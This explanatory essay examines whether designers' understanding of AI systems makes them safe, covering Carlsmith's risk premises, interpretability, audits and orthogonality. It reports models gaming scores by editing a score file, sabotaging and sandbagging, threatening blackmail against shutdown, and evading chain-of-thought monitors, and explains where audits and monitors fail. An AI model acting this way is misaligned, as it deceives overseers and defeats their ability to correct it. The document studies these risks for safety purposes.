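# Would an AI that its designers understand well be safe? The arguments for and against

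## The question and the argument it belongs to

Computer scientists, philosophers and people at AI companies disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of the worry is that a company will build a very capable system that pursues something its builders did not intend, and that people will find they cannot stop it. A common reply is that the builders would foresee the danger because they will understand and test their own product, and that they have every reason not to release something that might kill their customers and themselves.

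The strongest version of the reply starts from the claim that designers who understand a system can foresee what it will do in the conditions it will meet. If they foresee something dangerous, they will correct it, and if they cannot correct it, they will not release the system. A catastrophe would therefore happen only if designers foresaw it and released the system anyway, and almost nobody wants that. Designers do not need complete knowledge, just as an engineer can certify a bridge without knowing the position of every atom in the steel. They also do not need to get everything right the first time, provided that small failures come before large ones and people learn from them.

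The reply combines four steps, and the main arguments against it attack them in different places.

- **Understanding.** The designers know how the system works. Critics answer that nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour, and that researchers can explain only parts of what happens inside one.
- **Prediction.** Knowing how it works, they can tell what it will do. Against this, a system may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, because training gave it a goal that merely coincided with the intended one, or because it can recognise a test. Nor can designers assume that a clever system will be a decent one, if the orthogonality thesis is right that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal.
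- **Correction.** They can change what they do not like. The objection here is instrumental convergence, the claim that a few subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, serve a very wide range of goals. A system with those subgoals has a reason to resist the correction.
- **Motive.** They have reason to make the change, or to hold the system back. Economists' usual worry applies: much of the cost of a disaster falls on people outside the company, and a company that stops to fix things may lose to one that doesn't.

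These steps can fail separately. A company might understand its system perfectly and still release it because a rival is about to release something similar. Another might withhold its system because it knows how little it understands it. So the reply depends heavily on companies' motive for caution, and can hold even when they understand little if that motive is strong enough. Where self-interest doesn't make companies cautious enough, governments, courts and insurers would have to.

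### How developers make a model

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when a payroll program gets someone's tax wrong, an engineer can usually find the faulty line. Developers instead create modern AI models through deep learning. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, developers feed the network examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

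The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how developers train large models. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers adapt the base model for use. They may train it further on examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises others. The reward can reflect the preferences of human raters or, for mathematics and computer code, a check on whether the answer is correct.

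No one specifies what each weight should do. In a network for recognising images, the early layers learn to detect edges and the later ones faces, although no engineer wrote an edge detector. Yoshua Bengio applies this point to the designers' reply in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, arguing that engineers design how a system learns, and only indirectly how it behaves. They know the training procedure in detail because they wrote it, but they don't necessarily know what the finished weights compute. Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of current models as poorly understood.

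Correction runs into a related difficulty. Bengio points out that engineers can tell a system what is unacceptable only approximately, in ordinary language. This is enough if the system can easily reach its main goal while respecting every reading of what they said. Otherwise, a system that searches hard for a solution will tend to find a reading that satisfies the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose, much as lawyers look for profitable loopholes in a statute.

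Most of the dispute concerns AI agents rather than models that only answer questions. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer, with software that lets it plan, act, check the result and continue. The user states a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again with little supervision. An agent's bad decision may therefore take effect before anyone has seen it, whereas a person reads a chatbot's bad advice before acting on it.

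A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental subgoal* is something it pursues because that helps with a final goal. If someone's final goal is to see New York, buying a plane ticket is an instrumental subgoal. An AI system's "goal" is shorthand for the outcome it steers towards across many situations, whether or not it has desires or consciousness. Some philosophers doubt that this shorthand fits AI systems well. A user's instruction is also distinct from any final goal that training may have produced.

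A system is *aligned* if it has the goals and behaviour its designers intend, and *misaligned* otherwise. Misalignment comes in degrees. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. On the usual definitions this system is misaligned, but it is not worth worrying about, so an argument for catastrophe has to establish something much worse than imperfect alignment.

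### Carlsmith's six premises

The fullest version of that argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith used six premises to estimate how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He is concerned with systems that have all three of these properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power would achieve. The labels below are Thorstad's, and the probabilities are Carlsmith's from April 2021.

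| Premise | What it claims, for the years to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
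| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure is the chance that the premise is true given that all the earlier ones are, which is why multiplying them makes sense:

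0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises there. The table therefore records his 2021 estimates and is a convenient worked example.

Halving any one of the six numbers halves the result, to about 2.6%. A sceptic who halves alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment together gets 0.6%. Someone who treats possibility and incentives as certain and leaves the rest unchanged gets 9.9%. Doubling alignment difficulty to 80% raises the original figure to 10.3%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about single premises can therefore move a person's estimate between "negligible" and "one in ten". Carlsmith also got a wide range, from about 1% to about 40%, when he tried low and high values for every premise. He admitted that his central estimate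 varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Alignment difficulty concerns only the inputs that a system would meet in use. Carlsmith thinks it is very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances. He is much less sure that it is hard to build one that behaves acceptably where people deploy it, with its abilities limited and its behaviour monitored. This helps the designers' reply, because they then need to predict behaviour over a narrower range. "Incentives" also has a special sense. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer a fireproof one.

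The last premise is partly a moral judgement. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Someone who expected AI systems to create a wonderful world of their own might deny that losing power to them would be such a catastrophe. Anyone who counts the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself can drop the premise, which leaves a probability of 5.4%.

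### Where the designers' reply enters

Carlsmith had already given the designers' reply some weight in these numbers. He put 60% on the premise that alignment is difficult being false, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release unless a system was actively deceiving its testers. He also thought it plausible that selecting hard against visible power-seeking during training would help a lot. And the people who decide on release face public backlash, regulation, legal liability and danger to themselves. He put 35% on the power-seeking premise being false, largely for similar reasons. Companies and governments work to avoid mistakes that do a trillion dollars of damage, and he expected earlier, smaller failures to serve as warnings.

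He didn't go further mainly because there are many developers, and they vary widely in caution. He expected the less responsible ones to use such systems despite the risk, which would pressure the others to follow or be left behind. The designers' reply has to hold for every developer able to build a dangerous system, so a claim about what a sensible company would do is not enough.

He also took seriously the possibility that people could correct problems after release. Bad incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, as nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. He saw several ways for this to go wrong. Capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to learn from the failures. Safer methods might be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that careful developers fall behind. Or a misaligned system might behave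 well for a long time after release because trying to seize power openly was not yet worth the risk of detection.

Another objection is to multiplying the probabilities at all. People hesitate to assign 95% or 99% to any single claim, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. They may also fail to fully assume that the earlier premises are true when estimating the later ones. Carlsmith acknowledged both problems and tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He chose those numbers to be consistent with the first set, so the agreement between the two results is weak support. He also noted that catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, so the product is a lower bound even for catastrophes of this type.

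*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* goes further and objects to the report's starting point. The report starts from what must happen for a catastrophe to occur. It could instead have started from what must happen for the world to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Safety would then have the long list of requirements, and multiplying their probabilities would lower the estimate for safety. The same method can be applied to the four steps of the designers' reply. If each step has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. A failed step is still far from a catastrophe, but the calculation shows how much confidence in each step is needed if the reply is to make the case for safety on its own.

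### Who rejects which premise

People who think the danger is serious include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They are not equally pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bengio argues that, with stakes this high, no one should conclude there is nothing to worry about without very strong evidence of safety, which he has not found.

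The sceptics dispute different premises. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun mainly deny the power-seeking premise. They think that evolution gave humans their appetite for dominance and survival, and that engineers don't need to build one into a machine. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, mainly dispute the disempowerment premise. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did, which would leave people time to adapt and stay in charge. Thorstad focuses on whether instrumental convergence supports the alignment difficulty and power-seeking premises. He agrees that power would be useful for many goals, but finds no good argument that a wide range of AI systems would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He also mentions people who reject the possibility or catastrophe premises outright.

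Only some of this depends on designers understanding their systems. If Thorstad is right, many systems would be safe from this particular danger even if their designers had little idea how they worked. Someone who thinks he is wrong could still trust designers to notice the problem and deal with it.

Carlsmith's career complicates the motive step. In late 2025 he left to join Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, to help design the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought was typical there. He granted that the company plays some part in speeding up the race to build advanced AI, but he judged it good for the world on balance, though without much certainty. Some people who foresee a danger go ahead because they expect the technology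 to arrive anyway and think it will go worse without them, whereas the designers' reply assumes that such people will hold back.

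## What it means to understand an AI system, and how far anyone does

The designers' reply begins with the claim that designers will understand what they build. "Understand" can refer to at least four kinds of knowledge, and a company can have one without the others:

- how its engineers built and trained the system
- what the system will do in conditions like those they have tested
- which internal computations produce that behaviour
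- what the system is aiming at

Developers of today's large models know nearly everything about how the models are built, although nobody has read all of the training data. They can predict much of the behaviour they have tested, but they can explain only fragments of it in terms of internal mechanisms. They mostly have to infer a model's aims from its behaviour.

### What a chess engine's authors know

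Traditional chess engines, which have no neural network, show how much these kinds of knowledge can differ. Their programmers wrote every line of code. The program searches through the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on for many moves ahead. It scores the resulting positions with a formula based on piece counts, king safety and similar factors. Then it picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well.

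The engine's programmers understand all of this, but they can't predict its move in a complicated position without running it, because it examines millions of positions and they would have to do the same by hand. If they could reliably predict its moves, they could play as well as it does, and most of them play much worse.

The programmers of a chess engine can predict that it will play to win, because they wrote its scoring formula, and that it will beat them, because they know how strong it is. They can predict almost nothing about how the game will unfold, but afterwards they can explain any of the engine's moves by printing out the lines of play it searched.

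Developers don't write such a formula into a language model, so they are more like someone who has to infer a chess engine's goal from its games. An engine that only tried to capture as many pieces as possible would win many games, and would look sound until it reached a position where it had to give up pieces to win.

Unpredictable behaviour is not always dangerous. A chess engine can only choose legal moves, so its developers have little need to predict which one it will choose. An AI agent with access to a computer can do far more, so its developers need to know more about what it will do.

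### Testing behaviour

Developers mostly predict a model's behaviour by testing it. In a behavioural evaluation, they give the model many tasks, and people or other models score what it does. Developers can do this without a theory of how the model works, and companies rely on it to check for dangerous abilities before release.

Suppose a model gets through 3,000 independent tests without doing anything forbidden. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of violations is then below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it could still commit as many as a thousand violations a day. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble the tasks customers will set, and some customers will be trying to break the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pointed out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that there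 are a huge number of ways to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Developers have to try a trick to discover that it works.

Tests are even weaker evidence about a system's aims. Amodei compares talking to a model to find out whether it is deceptive with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The way they answer might be informative, but nobody should rely on it.

A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*, might behave well only in the test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which leading models noticed signs that they were being tested and behaved differently as a result. *Sandbagging* is the related problem of a model hiding what it can do. Companies use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that underperformed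 on these tests could be released with too few safeguards.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. They began with individual neurons. Amodei recounts that researchers studying image-recognition networks found some neurons that respond to wheels and others that respond to cars. They also traced part of the car neuron's activity to wheel neurons in earlier layers.

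Language models turned out to be messier, because most of their neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated words and ideas. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts, which is called *superposition*. Researchers can partly undo this with a sparse autoencoder, a technique from signal processing that looks for combinations of neurons so that only a few combinations are active at any moment. Many of these combinations, called *features*, match a recognisable idea. Anthropic found one for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent.

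Researchers can also change a feature and watch what happens. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

A *circuit* is a group of features that work together. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the feature for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to produce "Austin".

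In early 2025, Amodei also described how much researchers had yet to find. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. Researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions.

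A catalogue missing 97% of a model's features can help find problems but is little help in ruling them out. If a feature for deception is active while the model writes a report, someone should investigate the report. If no known feature for deception is active, the model may be honest, or the relevant feature may be among those missing from the catalogue.

### Reading concepts that a model does not write down

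A newer method doesn't need a catalogue. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's models for patterns that a model is disposed to put into words. For each position in a text, every layer of the network passes on a long list of numbers, h, and the model chooses its next word from the list at the final layer. The researchers calculated how a small change to h at some layer ℓ would alter the final list. They averaged the answer over many positions and a thousand prompts:

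J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying the numbers at layer ℓ by J_ℓ and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words name concepts that the model is likely to mention, now or later. Averaging across contexts removes most of the effects specific to a single context and leaves the model's general tendency to say a word.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and it answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the ranking partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

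The same patterns help detect misbehaviour. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it by asking it to improve a system's performance score. The model instead edited the file that held the score, and while it typed the false values, "manipulation" was among the top words inside it. Anthropic also examined a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code. It found "secretly" and "fraud" inside the model at the start of its responses, even when the request was ordinary and the code looked unremarkable.

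These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, though. When Anthropic removed them, the model could still write fluently and recall facts from a passage, but it mostly failed at multi-step reasoning. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in good Spanish. Well-practised skills apparently don't depend on the patterns that this method can read.

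Misbehaviour might also bypass them if training had reinforced it often enough to make it automatic. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method can miss a concept with no single-word name. They call the method a useful addition to the auditor's tools but do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring alignment.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. One was Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he reports reproducing the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. He expects the method to be moderately useful to auditors, mainly for suggesting what to investigate. He also expects many false alarms and doesn't expect it to flag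 everything important, though he says basically no existing interpretability technique would.

Anthropic also used the method to study evaluation awareness. Its researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a contrived scenario as an email assistant, where it read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail, as some earlier models had, but "fake" and "fictional" were among the top words the method found inside it before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for these words and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

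Anthropic concluded that the model's earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on its recognising that it was being tested. Customers do not use the altered model, and suppressing several patterns at once could have had other effects. Even so, the perfect score gave a misleading picture of how the model was disposed to behave. Repeating the test would not have corrected that picture, and Anthropic found the problem because it could examine the model's internal workings.

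### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Companies have other models read this text for signs of trouble. It is convenient evidence about a model's aims, because a model working through a complicated fraud may well write down the plan in ordinary language.

A model can also do some of its reasoning without writing it down, as the spider example shows. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

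In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its *monitorability* had fallen. Monitorability is how much incriminating information a model's chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves, according to the technical documentation quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*. The same documentation calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

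OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast gives the score for this control as 60.9%, up from 16.1%. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing its reasoning in innocent-looking text. It also stressed that these findings come largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

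In the same document, OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both findings may well be right, but a model can get fewer flags because it misbehaves less or because its monitor catches less. The more the monitor relies on written reasoning, the harder a fall in monitorability makes it to tell these explanations apart. Deleted files and unauthorised purchases still show up in the record of the model's actions, so the doubt is mainly about behaviour that looks innocent unless one knows the reason for it. OpenAI concluded that alignment audits need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

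Forkast links the loss of legibility to Astra's design, in which the network repeatedly processes its internal results so that it can do more reasoning before it writes anything. The safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping the chain of thought monitorable.

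### Blind audits

Nobody knows whether an ordinary model has a hidden aim, so nobody can tell from auditing one how good the auditors are. A blind audit tests them on a model that one group of researchers has trained to have a known problem, which a second group has to find without knowing what it is.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes such an experiment, which Anthropic ran in March 2025. Companies often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores its answers. Anthropic's researchers taught a version of Claude that reward models have 52 quirks, all of them invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these quirks to get high scores, whatever the user wanted, and to hide this aim if anyone asked about it.

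Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three of them had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three worked out what it was doing. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed despite a lot of effort.

The winning teams had two advantages over the other team, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed. Amodei says that some teams made productive use of interpretability tools, but a team might also have found the answer in the training data. The experiment gives the designers' reply some support, because a developer has the same access as the teams that succeeded. Outside testers and customers who can only send messages have no more access than the team that failed. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a different model.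 Simple outside methods failed to reveal the hidden aim, although a feature inside the model was active when the model exploited the quirks.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or damaging code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models at work. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs and got all five right.

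The automated auditor did much worse without Bowman. Only one of the three saboteurs could be identified from its overall reports and average scores. Bowman found clear evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. In one, the model considered that a suspicious request might be a trap, and that refusing it could earn trust and more freedom for sabotage later. A model that writes this down is fairly easy to catch, and the researchers had not trained any of the saboteurs to hide.

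Concealment made the task far harder for Taylor and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform on certain tests, which is known as sandbagging. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. When it could also train the models further, it classified two correctly, slightly worse than chance.

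The further training worked better as a remedy. Training on one correct worked answer from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A developer may therefore be able to remove this kind of concealment without knowing whether it was there.

Taylor and colleagues caution that these results may not generalise far. Because they instilled the underperformance directly, it may be harder to spot and easier to remove than sandbagging that a model reasons its way into. They also had few models and a single team of investigators, so they do not estimate how often such audits would fail. Still, the contrast with Bowman's perfect score is large enough to suggest that an audit's record against careless models is a poor guide to how well it would work against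 models that conceal their behaviour.

### Whether understanding keeps pace with capability

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced systems, as an MRI scan does in patients. He also thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these dates, such systems could arrive several years before interpretability can reliably check them. Anthropic set a nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

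Nanda was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in a personal capacity in May 2025, he argued that current lines of research would not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He still thought interpretability was worth funding as one layer in a set of imperfect defences.

How much it helps to combine safety checks depends on whether they fail together. Suppose three checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the model gets past all three because it can recognise a test, the combined miss rate stays close to 20%. Methods that examine a model's internals are valuable partly because they may fail for different reasons from behavioural tests.

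Later in 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team would stop trying to reverse-engineer models completely and concentrate on methods whose usefulness it could check on existing models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

Some results since then favor the optimists. By July 2026 Anthropic could read some of the concepts that a model was using but not writing down. The method is practical to use on large numbers of conversations, and a researcher at a rival company confirmed the main findings on a different model. Automation may help further, because AI systems already label features and carry out parts of audits. Two months later, though, OpenAI's most capable public model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning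 than the one before it. Researchers can therefore gain understanding through one method while losing it through another, and nobody has a common scale for comparing total understanding with the growth in capability.

It seems that developers in late 2026 can often find a problem when they have full access to a model and it isn't concealing much, but they can't show that a model has no serious problem. If the designers' reply rests on foresight rather than on companies' caution, it needs more than this. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is also only to detect most problems, so even if the company meets it on time, the problems it misses will have to be small enough for people to survive and learn from. Whether even a complete understanding would make a system safe is a separate dispute.

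## Whether any final goal can go with any level of intelligence

If intelligence led to good values, designers would need to understand much less about their system. They could make it very capable and leave it to work out that it shouldn't harm people. The orthogonality thesis implies that they can't count on this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He described the two as perpendicular axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent.

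Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but says the man could still be brilliant at planning his life around it.

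The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, a limit that people on both sides sometimes forget. Bostrom adds that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent system any particular goal. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study how AI models behave, presents its data as a challenge to the thesis because more general intelligence seems to bring common sense with it. If that pattern holds, it makes bizarre goals less likely, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

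Some combinations of goal and intelligence are impossible. A thermostat can't aim at a just society, because it has nowhere to store the idea. Bostrom acknowledges that complex motives need memory and processing power, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided that the goal doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence and isn't unmanageably complex. For example, an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function.

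These exceptions offer little reassurance about AI, because they mostly rule out simple minds with complicated goals. The worry is about powerful minds whose goals take no account of people, and such goals can be very simple.

### The paperclip maximiser

The usual example is an AI system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits Bostrom with the example in 2003. In it, the system becomes superintelligent and turns the whole world, including its people, into paperclips. Many readers object that such an intelligent system would realize that doing this was pointless.

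In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky imagines wealthy aliens offering people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces many, which they could do without special difficulty. They would study metallurgy and buy factories, and taking the job wouldn't make them less intelligent. A paperclip maximiser has to solve the same two problems, but it doesn't need the payment because it already ranks plans by the number of paperclips they produce.

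Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a formula with the same separation. An ideal agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of a plan = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

Suppose a tonne of steel will make a million paperclips or 20 hospital beds, and either plan has a 90% chance of working. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips scores the first plan at 900,000 and the second at 0. An agent whose utility is the number of beds scores them at 0 and 18. The agents agree on every probability but choose different plans. Greater intelligence would give both of them better probabilities and more plans to choose from, but it wouldn't determine what either of them counts.

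*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that decision theory simply assumes this separation. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair warning against treating the formula as a description of real minds, but it mainly concerns how intelligence arose in organisms. Even if an agent's knowledge and values were thoroughly mixed together, its values could still be terrible for humans.

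The story about the aliens has a different weakness. People who make paperclips for money want the money, so the story shows that the task is manageable, but not that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake and still be intelligent. Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. In the weak form, for any manageable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. (Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not a manageable goal.) In the strong form, that agent needn't be twisted or inefficient, and can be as good at making paperclips as a superintelligence that aliens were paying to make them.

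Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form would be false if a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only by being unable to think clearly about itself. But he points to mathematical designs for agents that can reason about and rewrite themselves while keeping whatever goal their designers choose. By early 2017, the most advanced of these designs still needed impossible amounts of computing power. They are evidence against the idea that self-reflection always leads to one goal, but they don't show whether every goal is equally easy to preserve in a machine that someone could build.

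### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong tries to argue from idealised agents to real ones. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In theory it is the best of the agents that maximise a reward signal, and it works with any reward. Since any measurable goal can be turned into a reward, the thesis seems true of agents like this, but no computer could run AIXI.

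He then imagines giving an AIXI-like agent some goal G and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G as well as possible. If the agent succeeded, a highly intelligent machine with that goal would be physically possible, even though the agent that designed it isn't.

A designer might fail for some goals. Armstrong argues that anyone who thinks so must believe there is a goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm can have. It follows that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive could not build an algorithm with that goal, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. Because Armstrong counts a society as a kind of agent, it also follows that a rich and determined society could not achieve G itself. He thinks this runs against everything we know about human nature.

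This makes denying the thesis look far-fetched, but it is not a proof. A society might pursue G only because someone had threatened it, and the example of the aliens' money has the same problem. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for systems people could build, but don't prove it.

The rest of his paper is about those systems. For human-level AI, he notes that humans have had goals as different as those of saints and serial killers, and argues that if people can build such an AI at all, they could give it any of those goals. The argument is harder to make for superhuman AI, since the process of becoming superhuman might push every system towards the same few goals. Armstrong replies that this would have to happen even when the builders knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. Builders with immoral goals, for instance, would try to make a system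 that didn't care about morality.

His best argument concerns an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask what each action would lead to, then take the one that best served G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. So anyone who thinks such agents are impossible must think that nobody could build an oracle, or that nobody could use one this way. That is hard to believe, given how often people take advice from experts whose goals they don't share.

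### Whether an intelligent agent would be moved by moral truths

The most popular objection is based on the observation that clever people tend to reason better, presumably about morality too. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects the conclusion that a superintelligence must have good goals, but he takes the intuition seriously. In a summary of the paper, he cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, the physicist Philipp Lenard and Ted Kaczynski. Neither set of examples is much evidence about AI. All humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so even a strong link between intelligence and decency in humans might come from something that an AI system lacks.

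The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act. Two people might both believe that a charity saves lives cheaply, but only one donates. On Hume's view, the donor also has a desire, such as wanting fewer people to die. If he was right, a system could know every moral truth and not act on any of them.

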